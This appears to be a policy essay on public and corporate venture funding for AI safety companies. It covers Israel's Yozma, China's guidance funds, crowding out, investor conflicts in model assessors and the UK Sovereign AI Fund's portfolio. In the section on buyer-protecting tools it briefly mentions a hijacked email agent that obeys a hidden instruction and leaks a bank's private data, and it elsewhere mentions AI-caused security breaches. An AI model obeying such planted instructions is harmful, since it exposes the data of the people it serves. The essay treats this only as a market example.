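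The abstract still reports better exits for companies with mixed funding but attributes them largely to the extra investment. In the working paper, adjusting for the amount raised removed only about 30% of the advantage of a minority public share. The abstract also omits the working paper's warning about large public shares and its findings on hot markets and ownership. Bertoni and Quas (2022), in *Government Venture Capital Funds*, cite the article for an estimate that over a quarter of venture-backed companies worldwide had received government money. The working paper's figure was 9%, so the sample or the definition of public funding probably changed as well.

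None of this refutes the earlier results, but a government should not treat "keep the public share below half" as an established rule. The newer result also has a weakness, since governments may expand their funds where venture capital is already growing.

Bertoni and Quas's review of the wider literature also finds that combining public and private funding seems to work best. Public venture money on its own has at best a negligible effect on companies' growth and innovation. In European studies, groups of public and private investors increased growth only when a private investor led them. Early European research found little sign that public funds attract private money, but more recent work suggests that on average they do. Bertoni and Quas describe the evidence on crowding out as mixed, partly because the programmes differ so much.

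Berger and colleagues distinguish between funds that try to increase the total supply of venture capital and funds that try to direct it to neglected regions or technologies. A fund for AI safety would be the second kind, so national totals and exit rates are poor measures of its success. Bertoni and Quas cite American and European studies in which more public investment was accompanied by a larger share of private money going to young companies and less-developed regions. That result is closer to the goal of an AI safety fund, although the studies show only correlations.

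### Israel's Yozma and the option to buy out the state

Supporters of public venture capital usually cite Yozma, a $100 million program that Israel started in 1993. It put most of the money into ten new venture funds, taking up to 40% of each. Private managers chose the companies, and each fund had to include an experienced foreign investor. For five years, the private partners could buy the state's stake for roughly its original price plus interest.

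Suppose the state puts $8 million into a fund and private investors put in $12 million. If the fund's investments double to $40 million, the private investors would normally receive $24 million. With the option, they can buy out the state for, say, $10 million and keep the remaining $30 million. If the investments lose half their value, the private investors leave the option unused and share the loss with the state. The subsidy therefore rewards managers who choose investments well, whereas the Canadian tax credit paid investors before the fund had made any investments.

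Most of the Yozma funds used the option to buy out the government's stake, and Israel's venture industry grew very quickly. But people study Yozma because it succeeded, and conditions were favourable. Many engineers had just arrived from the former Soviet Union, the armed forces trained others, and American investors were about to start a technology boom. Inbal, a slightly earlier Israeli programme that guaranteed investors against much of their losses, achieved little. That comparison suggests Yozma's design mattered, but it covers only two programmes. New Zealand adopted a similar buy-out option in 2002 and had no comparable boom.

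Canada later moved closer to this approach when Ontario and the federal government began investing in funds run by private managers. The Logic reports that the federal government has invested $1.2 billion this way, and that the funds it supported had invested $5.2 billion in Canadian companies by December 2023. One report concluded that the programmes had "crowded in" private capital. However, like In-Q-Tel's leverage ratio, these totals don't account for how much private investors would have invested anyway.

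Yozma's best feature, the option for private partners to buy out the state, could be a problem for AI safety. Partners use it when a fund is doing well, so the state would keep its influence only over the less successful companies. An AI safety fund that offered such an option would need to put any safety commitments, such as selling a tool to independent testers, into contracts that outlast its shareholding.

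### China's guidance funds

China has put public money into private funds on a far larger scale. Its "government guidance funds" pool money from central or local governments with other capital, often through outside managers, to support industries that officials favour. By the end of 2022 there were about 2,100 of them, with a combined target of nearly 13 trillion yuan, but they had raised only about half of that. Local governments often required managers to invest part of the money locally.

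Such conditions can deter good managers. In a field experiment, Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked Chinese fund managers to rate profiles of possible investors with randomly varied characteristics. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because their answers would be used to match them with real investors. On average, private firms disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. Bertoni and Quas report that the main reason was the risk of political interference. Because the characteristics were randomized, the experiment provides stronger causal evidence than any of the studies of exits, although it measures what managers want rather than how their companies perform.

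Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that Chinese government funds backed AI companies with weaker early results than those private funds chose. The companies nevertheless grew faster afterwards, and private investors tended to invest after the government did. These findings are consistent with a certification effect, but also with officials favouring companies they intended to help in other ways.

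The two studies are compatible, because a manager with plenty of offers can avoid the state's conditions, while a company with few offers may gain a lot from accepting them. An AI safety fund would face the same problem, since any condition that directs its money toward safety is a kind of interference. The companies most willing to accept such conditions may be those with the fewest alternatives.

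In January 2025 China's State Council told local governments not to set up funds to lure companies to their area, and encouraged them to relax local investment requirements. The central government also announced a 20-year national fund intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan. It is too early to know whether the new rules have made government money more welcome.

### Crowding out within AI

Private money for AI is so plentiful that AI as a whole resembles an extremely hot market. If the working paper's result applies to AI, a public fund that provided most of the money for a popular AI start-up would be making the riskiest kind of investment. But Brander and colleagues classified countries, not technologies, as hot or cold. Investors with billions for AI agents may still not fund a device that only treaty inspectors would buy.

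An average across a fund's portfolio can therefore mislead. Suppose a fund puts $20 million into interpretability companies that private investors were about to finance, and those investors withdraw the same amount. It puts another $20 million into compliance verification and attracts $5 million of private money that would not otherwise have been invested. Total additionality is $25 million on $40 million of public money, which looks respectable. But all of it comes from compliance verification, so the fund would have done better not to invest in interpretability.

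The investors who withdrew $20 million from interpretability will invest it elsewhere. If they choose a company that builds more capable models, the public fund has added nothing to safety and has indirectly financed capabilities. Crowding out mostly wastes public money in ordinary innovation policy, but here it could make the differential gain negative by advancing capabilities more than safety.

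Public money can also crowd out private research by raising researchers' salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of American federal research spending went into higher salaries. Firms that received no federal money had to pay more too, so they could afford less research.

AI safety is probably more exposed to this problem than most fields because so few people can do the work. In a hypothetical field of 300 specialists paid $500,000 each, salaries total $150 million a year. A public fund adds $30 million, enough to hire 60 more at that salary, but employers can find only 20. If the full $180 million goes to salaries, average pay rises to about $560,000, and a 20% increase in spending has increased the number of specialists by less than 7%.

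The effect also depends on where the 20 come from. An engineer who leaves a team that trains more capable models adds to safety work and slightly slows capabilities. One who leaves a government testing institute for a start-up may leave safety no better off, even though the start-up has added a job. Paying for doctoral students or retraining engineers from other fields would increase the supply, but that takes time.

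Computing power raises a similar problem when chips are scarce. If a fund buys computing time for its companies on the open market, it slightly raises the price for everyone, and a university group with a fixed budget will cut back before a large AI developer does. The price rise would be small if the fund's company writes verification software, and larger if the company must run big models thousands of times to test an interpretability method. Reserving time on a public supercomputer avoids the price rise but can still displace academic researchers who would have used the machine.

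A fund could reduce the risk by offering to fill only the last part of a funding round, after a private investor has agreed a price, and withdrawing if other investors want to provide that money. This would suit interpretability, which already has private investors. It would not work for a technology that has none, where the fund might have to provide most of the money itself. The working paper found no reliable harm from doing so when private capital was scarce. The fund would first need to find out whether investors are staying away because the benefits go to outsiders or because the product is bad. It would also need to check for private investors again before each round, because they may arrive once there is a product to show, as they did at SCI Semiconductor.

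## Corporate venture capital and the private market for AI safety tools

The investors that a public fund might displace include established companies. Their investment in young companies, known as corporate venture capital, is the closest private parallel to a state investing for a purpose beyond profit. In 2022 corporate funds invested almost $100 billion in about 5,000 funding rounds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls*.

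Many of these investors want a technology more than a return. One told the researchers Strebulaev and Wang that the company's finance chief would "write every investment off as an R&D expense" on the day of the deal, Stanford GSB reports. The researchers also found that corporate funds often lack clear objectives. Some funds report to the head of strategy and others to the finance chief or the head of development, and these executives have very different ideas about what the investments are for. A public fund for AI safety could have the same problem if security and industry ministries shared control of it.

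### What the parent company gets

Suppose a server chipmaker pays $5 million for 5% of a start-up with a safer controller. The chipmaker's engineers can see the design before competitors do. It may also get a seat at board meetings, where it can press for a version that suits its own chips. If the controller works, the chipmaker can try to buy the rest of a start-up it already knows well. If not, it has lost $5 million, probably much less than a failed project of its own would have cost.

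Corporate parents seem to invest in startups mainly to learn. They seldom buy the companies they back, though the option to do so gets a lot of attention. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* studied 381 programmes that American public companies started between 1980 and 2006. Fewer than a fifth of corporate investors ever bought a company they had backed, and those that did bought fewer than one in twenty.

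Dushnitsky and Lenox (2005), in *When do incumbents learn from entrepreneurial ventures?*, followed a large panel of public companies over 20 years and found that those that increased their venture investment later patented more. That fits the idea that parent companies learn from start-ups, but Ma's results suggest another explanation. Companies tend to start venture programmes when their own research is going badly. A fall of one standard deviation in a company's patent applications raised its chance of starting a programme that year by about 26%, and a similar fall in the quality of its patents raised it by 34%. Suppose a company that normally files 100 patents a year files only 70 one year and starts a fund. If it then returns to 100 for unrelated reasons, the 43% rise would look like an effect of the fund.

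Ma has better evidence of learning, because he looked at whose patents the parents cited. He compared each parent and start-up with similar companies that had no such tie. Before the investment, the parent was no more likely than its matched counterparts to cite the start-up's patents. In the five years afterwards, its chance of citing them rose by about 20 percentage points more than theirs did. Companies choose their investments, so this is not proof, but a general recovery in the parent's research would not explain why it became more likely to cite those particular start-ups.

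Corporate venture funds have no fixed life, but most end sooner than the ten years of an ordinary venture fund. The median corporate fund lasted four years, and 46% invested for three years or fewer. Parent companies tended to stop investing when their own research recovered. Neither a new chief executive nor failures among the start-ups explained the timing.

A typical corporate venture programme lasts for only two or three funding rounds, which is a problem for a start-up that needs money every eighteen months. An AI developer might back an interpretability company while its own researchers are stuck, then lose interest once they catch up. A public fund could be a more patient investor if its budget outlasts the government that created it.

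### What the start-ups get, and what they fear

A corporate investor can offer a start-up engineers who understand its technology. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) tested whether this helps by comparing companies with corporate backing to companies with only independent venture investors. Among companies that listed on a stock exchange, those with corporate backing produced 26.9% more patents in the three years before listing and 44.9% more in the four years starting from the listing. Their patents also received more citations.

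Corporate investors may have chosen companies that were already more inventive. To account for this, Chemmanur and colleagues matched companies on characteristics known to affect innovation, and the gaps stayed at about 25% and 45%. They also studied all venture-backed companies, including those that had not listed. Companies whose first round came from a corporate investor had patented about as much as the others by then, but patented more over the next five years. The researchers think corporate backing is more likely than selection to explain the difference, but accept that they cannot rule out selection.

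The advantage was larger when the start-up's technology was close to the parent's business. Corporate investors also waited longer before giving up on a struggling company. Both findings are relevant to interpretability, where progress is uncertain and the AI developers employ many of the people who can give useful advice.

But the parent may also copy a start-up's ideas or compete with it, and a founder who expects this may prefer an independent investor. Founders often wait to deal with corporate investors until patents protect their inventions. Some of the extra patents that Chemmanur and colleagues counted may therefore have been filed to protect start-ups from their own investors. *Pipes or Shackles?* (2019) adds that ties to established companies bring start-ups expertise but push their inventions in more conservative directions. Such ties would probably push a safety company toward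 tools that fit how AI developers already work, rather than tools that might lead them to delay a release.

Buying a company can also end its product. In a study of drug companies, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to stop a competing project. An AI developer has less reason to shut down an interpretability tool, because it could use the tool itself. But it might keep the tool private, and other developers and outside inspectors would then lose access to it.

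### Learning from start-ups that fail

Parent companies also gain when start-ups they backed fail. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, examined 40,599 venture-backed American start-ups that had gone public, been sold or failed. Of these, 7,808 had corporate investors, and the ones that failed had worked further from their parents' existing fields. After a failure, parents were especially likely to cite or buy the start-up's patents in areas new to them.

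Parent companies also hired some of the inventors, though only about 0.5% moved. Inventors from failed start-ups were roughly twice as likely to move if they had experience in a field new to the parent. Parents rarely copied the failed invention. They filed fewer patents in the same narrow category and slightly more in the broader field around it, perhaps because the failure had shown them what to avoid.

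Zhang found little sign that parent companies push start-ups into risky experiments for their own benefit. The start-ups that failed were already working far from the parent's field when it invested, and they moved no further from it afterwards than the successful ones did.

Corporate investors pay for this knowledge. Start-ups with corporate backing were valued an average of $54 million higher at the time of investment. After adjustment for industry, timing and other characteristics, corporate investors got back $0.72 less per dollar invested, when the average return was about $4. The comparison of returns covers only investments that ended in a sale or listing, so it leaves out most of the losses.

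A public fund has no research department to absorb what a failed company learned, but it could require the companies it funds to publish their code and negative results if they close. In interpretability, this would help researchers avoid wasting time on methods already found not to work. Without such a term, an AI developer could hire a failed company's engineers and use what they learned to build more capable models.

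### Where private money for AI safety has gone

Goodfire, the interpretability company that makes Ember, raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round that included Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire, dates the deal to April 2025. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable.

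Goodfire's next round raised $150 million, three times as much as the previous one, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company announced it in February 2026 in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The investors it named included Salesforce Ventures, a corporate fund, but not Anthropic.

Companies that evaluate or secure AI models have raised similar amounts. The table shows some of the larger rounds. *AI Safety*, an analysis by the market-research firm New Market Pitch, lists the backers of LMArena and Braintrust. The other details come from the companies' announcements.

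| Date | Company | Product | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Goodfire | Interpretability tools | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| July 2025 | Noma Security | Security for AI models and agents | $100 million | Evolution Equity Partners |
| September 2025 | Irregular | Security tests of advanced models | $80 million | Sequoia, Redpoint |
| January 2026 | LMArena | Rankings of models by users' votes | $150 million | Felicis, UC Investments |
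| February 2026 | Goodfire | Interpretability tools | $150 million | B Capital |
| February 2026 | Braintrust | Testing and monitoring of AI applications | $80 million | ICONIQ |

How much of this counts as safety is debatable. LMArena grew out of Chatbot Arena, one of the tests on which Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to score higher. A high ranking shows that users like a model, which is useful to know but hardly a safety result. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of how the field developed, puts venture investment in safety start-ups at only about $268 million. Goodfire's two funding rounds come to $200 million, so that figure either consists mostly of investment in one company or leaves out its larger round.

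The money is concentrated by any of these counts. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* finds that, even under a broad definition, five companies raised more than half of the total between early 2025 and early 2026. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* reports that companies outside North America made a third of the deals in the first part of 2026 but received only 2.8% of the capital. The sample was nine deals, so one large European round would change these shares. If the pattern is real, a public fund outside North America is less likely to crowd out private investors than an American one.

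Compliance verification is almost absent from this market. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026) lists ten leading companies as of June 2026, and none of them mainly sells technical checks on chips or models to regulators or treaty partners. The closest is Credo AI, whose software helps companies manage and document their own use of AI. This software serves the company being examined and does not provide a check that works when that company is unwilling to cooperate.

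### Who buys the start-ups

Investors in security start-ups have a plausible way to get their money back, because larger security and networking companies buy them. These are some of the main purchases, by the date of announcement:

| Date | Buyer | Start-up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Tests and protective filters for AI models |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Scans of AI models and software for threats |
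| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Controls on employees' use of AI tools |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Attack tests and filters for AI applications |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Protection against malicious instructions to models |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Filters and monitoring for AI applications |

All six buyers already sold security or networking products to thousands of companies, so buying a start-up could get its tool to far more users than the start-up's own sales staff would. Cisco, for example, built Robust Intelligence's technology into AI Defense, a product it announced five months after the deal. For this kind of tool, the funding gap between development and commercial sale looks fairly short, and a public fund would add little.

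AI developers have become possible buyers too. In October 2026 OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. A month later The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to learn why its AI had caused security breaches, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. Neither report describes a completed purchase.

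A price of $5 billion would be four times Goodfire's valuation nine months earlier. A public fund that owned 2% of such a company would receive $100 million, but it could not stop the sale. If the buyer then kept the tool for itself, the fund would have made an excellent return without achieving the purpose of its investment. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but that does not prevent a sale either. As with Yozma's buy-out option, the fund would need a contract to protect outside testers' access, and would have to get it before the company has other offers.

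### Tools that protect the buyer and tools that protect everyone else

The security start-ups found customers because their products mostly protect their buyers. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its email knows that a hidden instruction in a message could make the agent leak private data, and that the bank would bear much of the cost.

Suppose hijacked AI agents cost a bank $2 million a year on average, and a tool would halve that. The bank should pay up to $1 million a year for it. Now suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of helping to cause an accident that costs other people $1 billion. A tool that halves that chance is worth $5 million a year to society. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, the tool is worth just $500,000 a year to the developer, which won't buy it for $1 million even though it does five times as much good as the bank's tool.

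Some safety tools protect both the developer and the public. A developer wants to stop thieves from copying its model's weights because they are valuable, and everyone else benefits if criminals don't get them. This is a good reason to expect private investment in model security, although the developer will still spend too little if a theft would mostly harm outsiders.

Interpretability is harder to classify because customers use it for several purposes. Goodfire's partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the biology research organisation Arc Institute. The company says it has halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in training, and found a new class of signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying what a biological model had learned. It is also investing more in tools for training models. These products are attractive, and the medical one may do a lot of good,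 but none of them requires the company to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers.

Regulation could create the missing customers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals in the American Congress as of 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would affect demand in different ways:

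- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Developers would then have a strong reason to buy whatever evidence the regulator accepts.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and they would need tools. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the example above, full liability would raise the tool's value to the developer from $500,000 to $5 million.
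- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably do less for the market, although its evaluations could still need outside suppliers.

A start-up cannot easily raise money on this prospect. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is about the time between funding rounds. Regulators may also build their own tools or accept a cheap checklist. A developer that needs approval will look for an evaluation it can pass, so a law could create demand for lenient tests as well as good ones.

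### When more money would not help

A start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models needs access to them. It can practise on models whose weights are public, but developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret, for good reason. More investment does not solve this, because the developers decide who gets access.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from within the company. They work in a secure environment on its premises. A rival without such an invitation could not do the same work, even if it had more money.

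Computing power is a further constraint. In February 2026 Goodfire described how it records the internal activity of a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take a terabyte, so loading the model requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A well-funded company can rent those, but a university group may struggle to.

Grant figures alone understate the resources going into interpretability research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* calculates that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That ratio suggests a severe funding shortage, but it leaves out the researchers AI developers employ and the $200 million investors put into Goodfire.

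A public fund should ask what is holding a company back. If the company lacks access to developers' systems, a government can help more by negotiating with developers, or by requiring them to admit qualified testers, than by buying shares. If it lacks customers, a purchase order will help more than a second round of funding. Money is most likely to be the constraint for products that are slow and expensive to develop, such as secure chips.

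### AI developers that fund their own checkers

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire raises a question that a carmaker's investment in a battery company does not, because Goodfire's product can expose faults in its investors' own models.

There is a good case for such investment. AI developers have technical judgement that most investors and officials lack, and they can let a start-up try its tools on models that outsiders never see. The results of Chemmanur and colleagues suggest that such expertise helps, particularly when the start-up works in a field close to the parent's. If developers stopped funding interpretability now, nobody would be ready to replace the money.

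The case against AI developers investing in safety-tool companies is that a company rarely embarrasses the people it depends on. Without hiding anything, it can choose tests that are likely to go well, describe a bad result cautiously, or work on products for training and leave auditing to someone else. A small shareholding gives a developer little formal control, but the prospect of another contract, or of being bought by the developer, may influence the company much more.

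Goodfire's shareholders had conflicting interests in its work when OpenAI named it as an independent assessor in November 2026. That same day, *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed The Information's report of takeover talks between the two companies. Goodfire's shareholders could gain billions from a sale to the company it was assessing, but one of them was OpenAI's main rival, which might prefer a harsh assessment. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI and now worked at Goodfire. These ties make Goodfire's assessment harder for outsiders to rely on, though they are not evidence that it will be biased in either direction.

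OpenAI's rules for the assessors cover conflict disclosures, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. These rules are worth having, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it, and the company being assessed wrote the rules.

Developers could also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to do so, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A rival has the expertise and a motive to find faults, but it also has a reason to be lenient because its own model would be tested in turn. Neither company would want to share its secrets, either.

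It would be better for developers to provide access and technical advice while a regulator chose and paid the assessor, perhaps from a fee on all developers. Companies like Goodfire could still take private investment and sell tools to AI laboratories, but they would not assess a laboratory that owned part of them or was negotiating to buy them. But this would disqualify some of the best people in a very small field. A public fund could help by backing a few assessors that take no money from developers, and it should expect to support them for a long time.

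## The UK Sovereign AI Fund: a test in progress

An assessor that refuses money from AI developers needs another source of funding, and Britain now has a public fund that could provide it. The Sovereign AI Fund opened on 16 April 2026 with £500 million for British AI companies, and "Trust, Safety & Assurance" is one of its six priority sectors. By early December it had announced equity investments in nine companies, none of which has AI safety as its main product.

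### What the fund offers

The fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) sets out a plan to invest early, on market terms and alongside private investors, in the hope of attracting more private money to Britain.

The fund's non-cash benefits are more distinctive than its money, which any venture fund can offer. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* promised up to 1 million hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU, the usual chip for AI), visa decisions within a working day and help finding public-sector customers. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) values the first 3 million GPU hours at about £14 million. At that rate, a full allocation is worth roughly £4.7 million, as much as a medium-sized investment. The fund also pays for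 a company's first ten visas for researchers. A safety company might value the visas more than the money, because there are so few specialists to hire.

The fund's chair, James Wise, is a partner at the London venture firm Balderton. At the launch, he described meeting a company's founders on Monday, checking the business on Tuesday and deciding on Wednesday, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*. Speed is an advantage in a field that changes this quickly, but a day is not long enough to work out whether a product will help safety more than capability. In-Q-Tel's engineers can spend months just finding out whether a product works.

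Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in *Sovereign AI Fund* that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk. A committee chaired by the managing partner, rather than ministers, makes individual investments up to a set limit, through a company the government owns. Ministers who wanted more money to go to safety could therefore change the mission without choosing companies themselves.

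The fund's budget and priorities changed in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the increase at £60 million, but the government's announcements after the Budget put it at £140 million, which brings the total to £640 million. The fund also added a sixth priority, physical and industrial AI, which covers robots, autonomous systems and AI in factories.

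### Nine shareholdings

The last column of this table gives the priority sector that seems to fit each product best. It is not an official label.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | Product | Closest priority sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Callosum | Software that spreads AI work across different kinds of chip | Compute and infrastructure |
| 27 April | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience | Foundation models |
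| 12 May | Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing medicines | Health and life sciences |
| July | CuspAI | AI for designing materials | Scientific discovery |
| 3 August | OLIX | Chips for running trained AI models | Compute and infrastructure |
| 14 October | Augur | Software that detects unusual behaviour across cameras and sensors | No clear match |
| 5 November | Potential Sciences | Physics-based AI for chemistry | Scientific discovery |
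| 11 November | Fractile | Faster and cheaper AI chips | Compute and infrastructure |
| 23 November | Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | Physical and industrial AI |

Six other companies received computing time in April without an investment in shares:

- Prima Mente builds biological models to study brain diseases.
- Cosine makes coding agents for defence and regulated industries.
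- Cursive develops agents that keep learning while people use them.
- Doubleword makes software for running AI models efficiently.
- Twig Bio uses AI to design microbes for manufacturing.
- Odyssey builds models that simulate physical environments.

In return, several of them gave the fund a right of first refusal, which lets it invest before others when they next raise money. None of the six is mainly a safety company either. Doubleword comes closest, because its software also helps organisations audit the models they run. Cursive's work could make safety harder to check, because a test before release covers less if the agent keeps changing afterwards.

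Agon is the hardest shareholding to classify. Testing military AI in the real world is slow and expensive, so Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can see, for example, whether a system still works when an enemy disrupts its communications. In the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), Narayan said the company would help make such technology reliable and trustworthy. Agon's chief executive, Tristam Constant, said the goal was systems that "outperform adversary capabilities".

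Both descriptions may be accurate. If a simulation shows that a drone misidentifies targets when its signal is jammed, the army can stop using it in those conditions, or engineers can retrain it in the same simulation until it identifies targets correctly, and the army can then use it in more places. Agon is a defence company with a testing product, and that product would have a better claim to be safety-differentiated if Agon sold it to independent testers who could block a system's use.

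Augur uses AI to protect people from dangers other than AI. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur* describes the company's software for guarding public spaces and important infrastructure. The fund is also giving Augur time on Isambard-AI, which Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) calls Britain's most powerful supercomputer. The software may prevent attacks, but it also makes AI surveillance more capable.

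### How much nine investments can show

The portfolio is evidence of the fund's priorities, but there are no results to judge yet. The fund's oldest investment was made less than eight months ago, which is less than half the usual gap between funding rounds. Higher valuations in later rounds would not be evidence of success, because the valuations of AI companies may be rising in general.

Nine investments are limited evidence even of the fund's priorities. If the fund had picked one of the six sectors at random each time, with equal chances, it would have missed any particular one about 19% of the time. Including the six recipients of computing time lowers that to about 6%. There is also no reason to expect equal numbers across sectors. Perhaps few British safety companies were raising money this year, or some turned down offers from the fund. The fund could publish the number of applicants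 in each sector without naming them, which would show whether safety companies are failing to apply or failing to be chosen.

It would be harder to excuse the same result after thirty investments.

The fund has done a little more for safety as a customer. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a scheme to spend up to £100 million on contracts with start-ups and other small companies. The scheme opened with four challenges, covering the health service, defence, efficient computing and the safe adoption of AI agents. For the AI agents challenge, companies can propose either a way for an organisation's head of security to judge a particular agent's risks, or monitoring and controls that reduce them.

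This topic is well written because, like the broader topics in the Air Force competitions, it names an outcome and lets companies choose the method. It also favours solutions that can spread widely, such as those built on open-source software. But it mostly concerns risks to the organisation using the agent, and that organisation already has a reason to pay for protection. Tools for finding dangers to everyone else lack a customer, and the government could become one by buying them through the same scheme.

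### Growth, independence and returns

Wise said companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success". This is a normal requirement for a venture fund, but it excludes a lot of safety technology. A device that only treaty inspectors would buy would not qualify, however useful it was. In-Q-Tel, by contrast, accepts low returns if the government gets a product it needs.

The government's other main aim is independence. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in March that the fund would anchor important AI companies in Britain. A minister spoke of economic resilience and less strategic dependency in the Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*.

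National independence can be a reason to invest in safety technology. A country that relies on foreign AI models has good reason to want its own means of testing them. Sovereign AI makes nearly this case on its website, where it argues that Britain need not build every model but can define the conditions for trusting them. A British testing company could meet all the fund's aims if hospitals and banks abroad also bought its product. But companies that make chips or new models can also meet those aims, often with a larger market.

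Owning shares in a frontier developer also gives the state a conflict of interest. The UK government announced in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* that it was investing in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that makes discoveries from its own experience rather than from human data. If it succeeds, a regulator may one day need to delay its product, and the delay would lose the government money on its shares. The loss on a small holding would hardly affect the Treasury, but ministers who have praised a company as a national champion may still be reluctant to stop it.

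### Does the fund speed up capability?

The fund does not disclose how much it invests in each company, but the size of the funding rounds suggests that its money often makes little difference. Isomorphic raised €1.8 billion (Tech.eu), CuspAI raised $450 million (Sovereign AI, 2026), and Fractile raised over £500 million at a valuation of more than £5 billion (Cabinet Office). An investment of £10 million, the top of the fund's usual range, would be less than 2% of Fractile's round and would buy less than 0.2% of the company.

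Fractile would very likely have found that last 2% elsewhere, since its other investors included Alphabet's growth fund, CapitalG, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Redpoint. The Isomorphic investment was also part of a larger raise, according to the UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*. The fund aims to invest early, where its money can have an outsized effect, yet Isomorphic, CuspAI and Fractile were all at least on their second major round. Small minority stakes do match the arrangement that Brander and colleagues associated with better exits, but they found that association across all industries, and it does little to show whether the money was needed.

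Low additionality limits the fund's potential harm as well as its benefit. If Fractile would have raised the same amount without the state, the state has not sped up its chips, and the main drawback is that £10 million did not go to a safety company. The fund is more likely to speed up capability where its help is hard to replace, which is more plausible for Potential Sciences than for Fractile. The fund invested in Potential Sciences' round of at least £10 million and also gave it supercomputer time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). The company works on chemistry, where faster progress is mostly welcome. Free computing time for Cursive or Cosine probably matters more to general AI capability than cash for Isomorphic.

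Government purchases may matter most. In early December the government agreed to buy £146.8 million of hardware from Fractile, OLIX and a third chip company, Lumai, which uses light to do computation. It called this an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it is ready for the market. The contracts are worth more than nine investments of £10 million each. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) presents the deal as industrial policy that will create 450 jobs. The deal is separate from the £140 million increase in the fund.

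Cheaper chips would also help safety to some extent, because interpretability research needs a lot of computing. Fractile's chief executive said the company's hardware would give the government's AI Security Institute access to powerful processors. But if a developer spends 2 of every 100 hours of computing on safety and a new chip halves the price, the same budget buys 4 hours for safety and 196 for everything else. Safety's share is still 2%, and the gap in hours has doubled. Cheap computing favours safety only if safety researchers get a disproportionate share of it, which the state can arrange on its own supercomputers but not in the rest of the market.

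A government could still reasonably back these companies, because somebody will build better chips and models and it may prefer that they do so within reach of its regulators. This can help with safety only if the government uses its position to make demands. Owning 0.2% of a company gives it little power to do that. But as a buyer of £146.8 million of hardware, it could ask for chips that prove what software they are running, and as a provider of free supercomputer time, it could require a company to let the AI Security Institute test its models.

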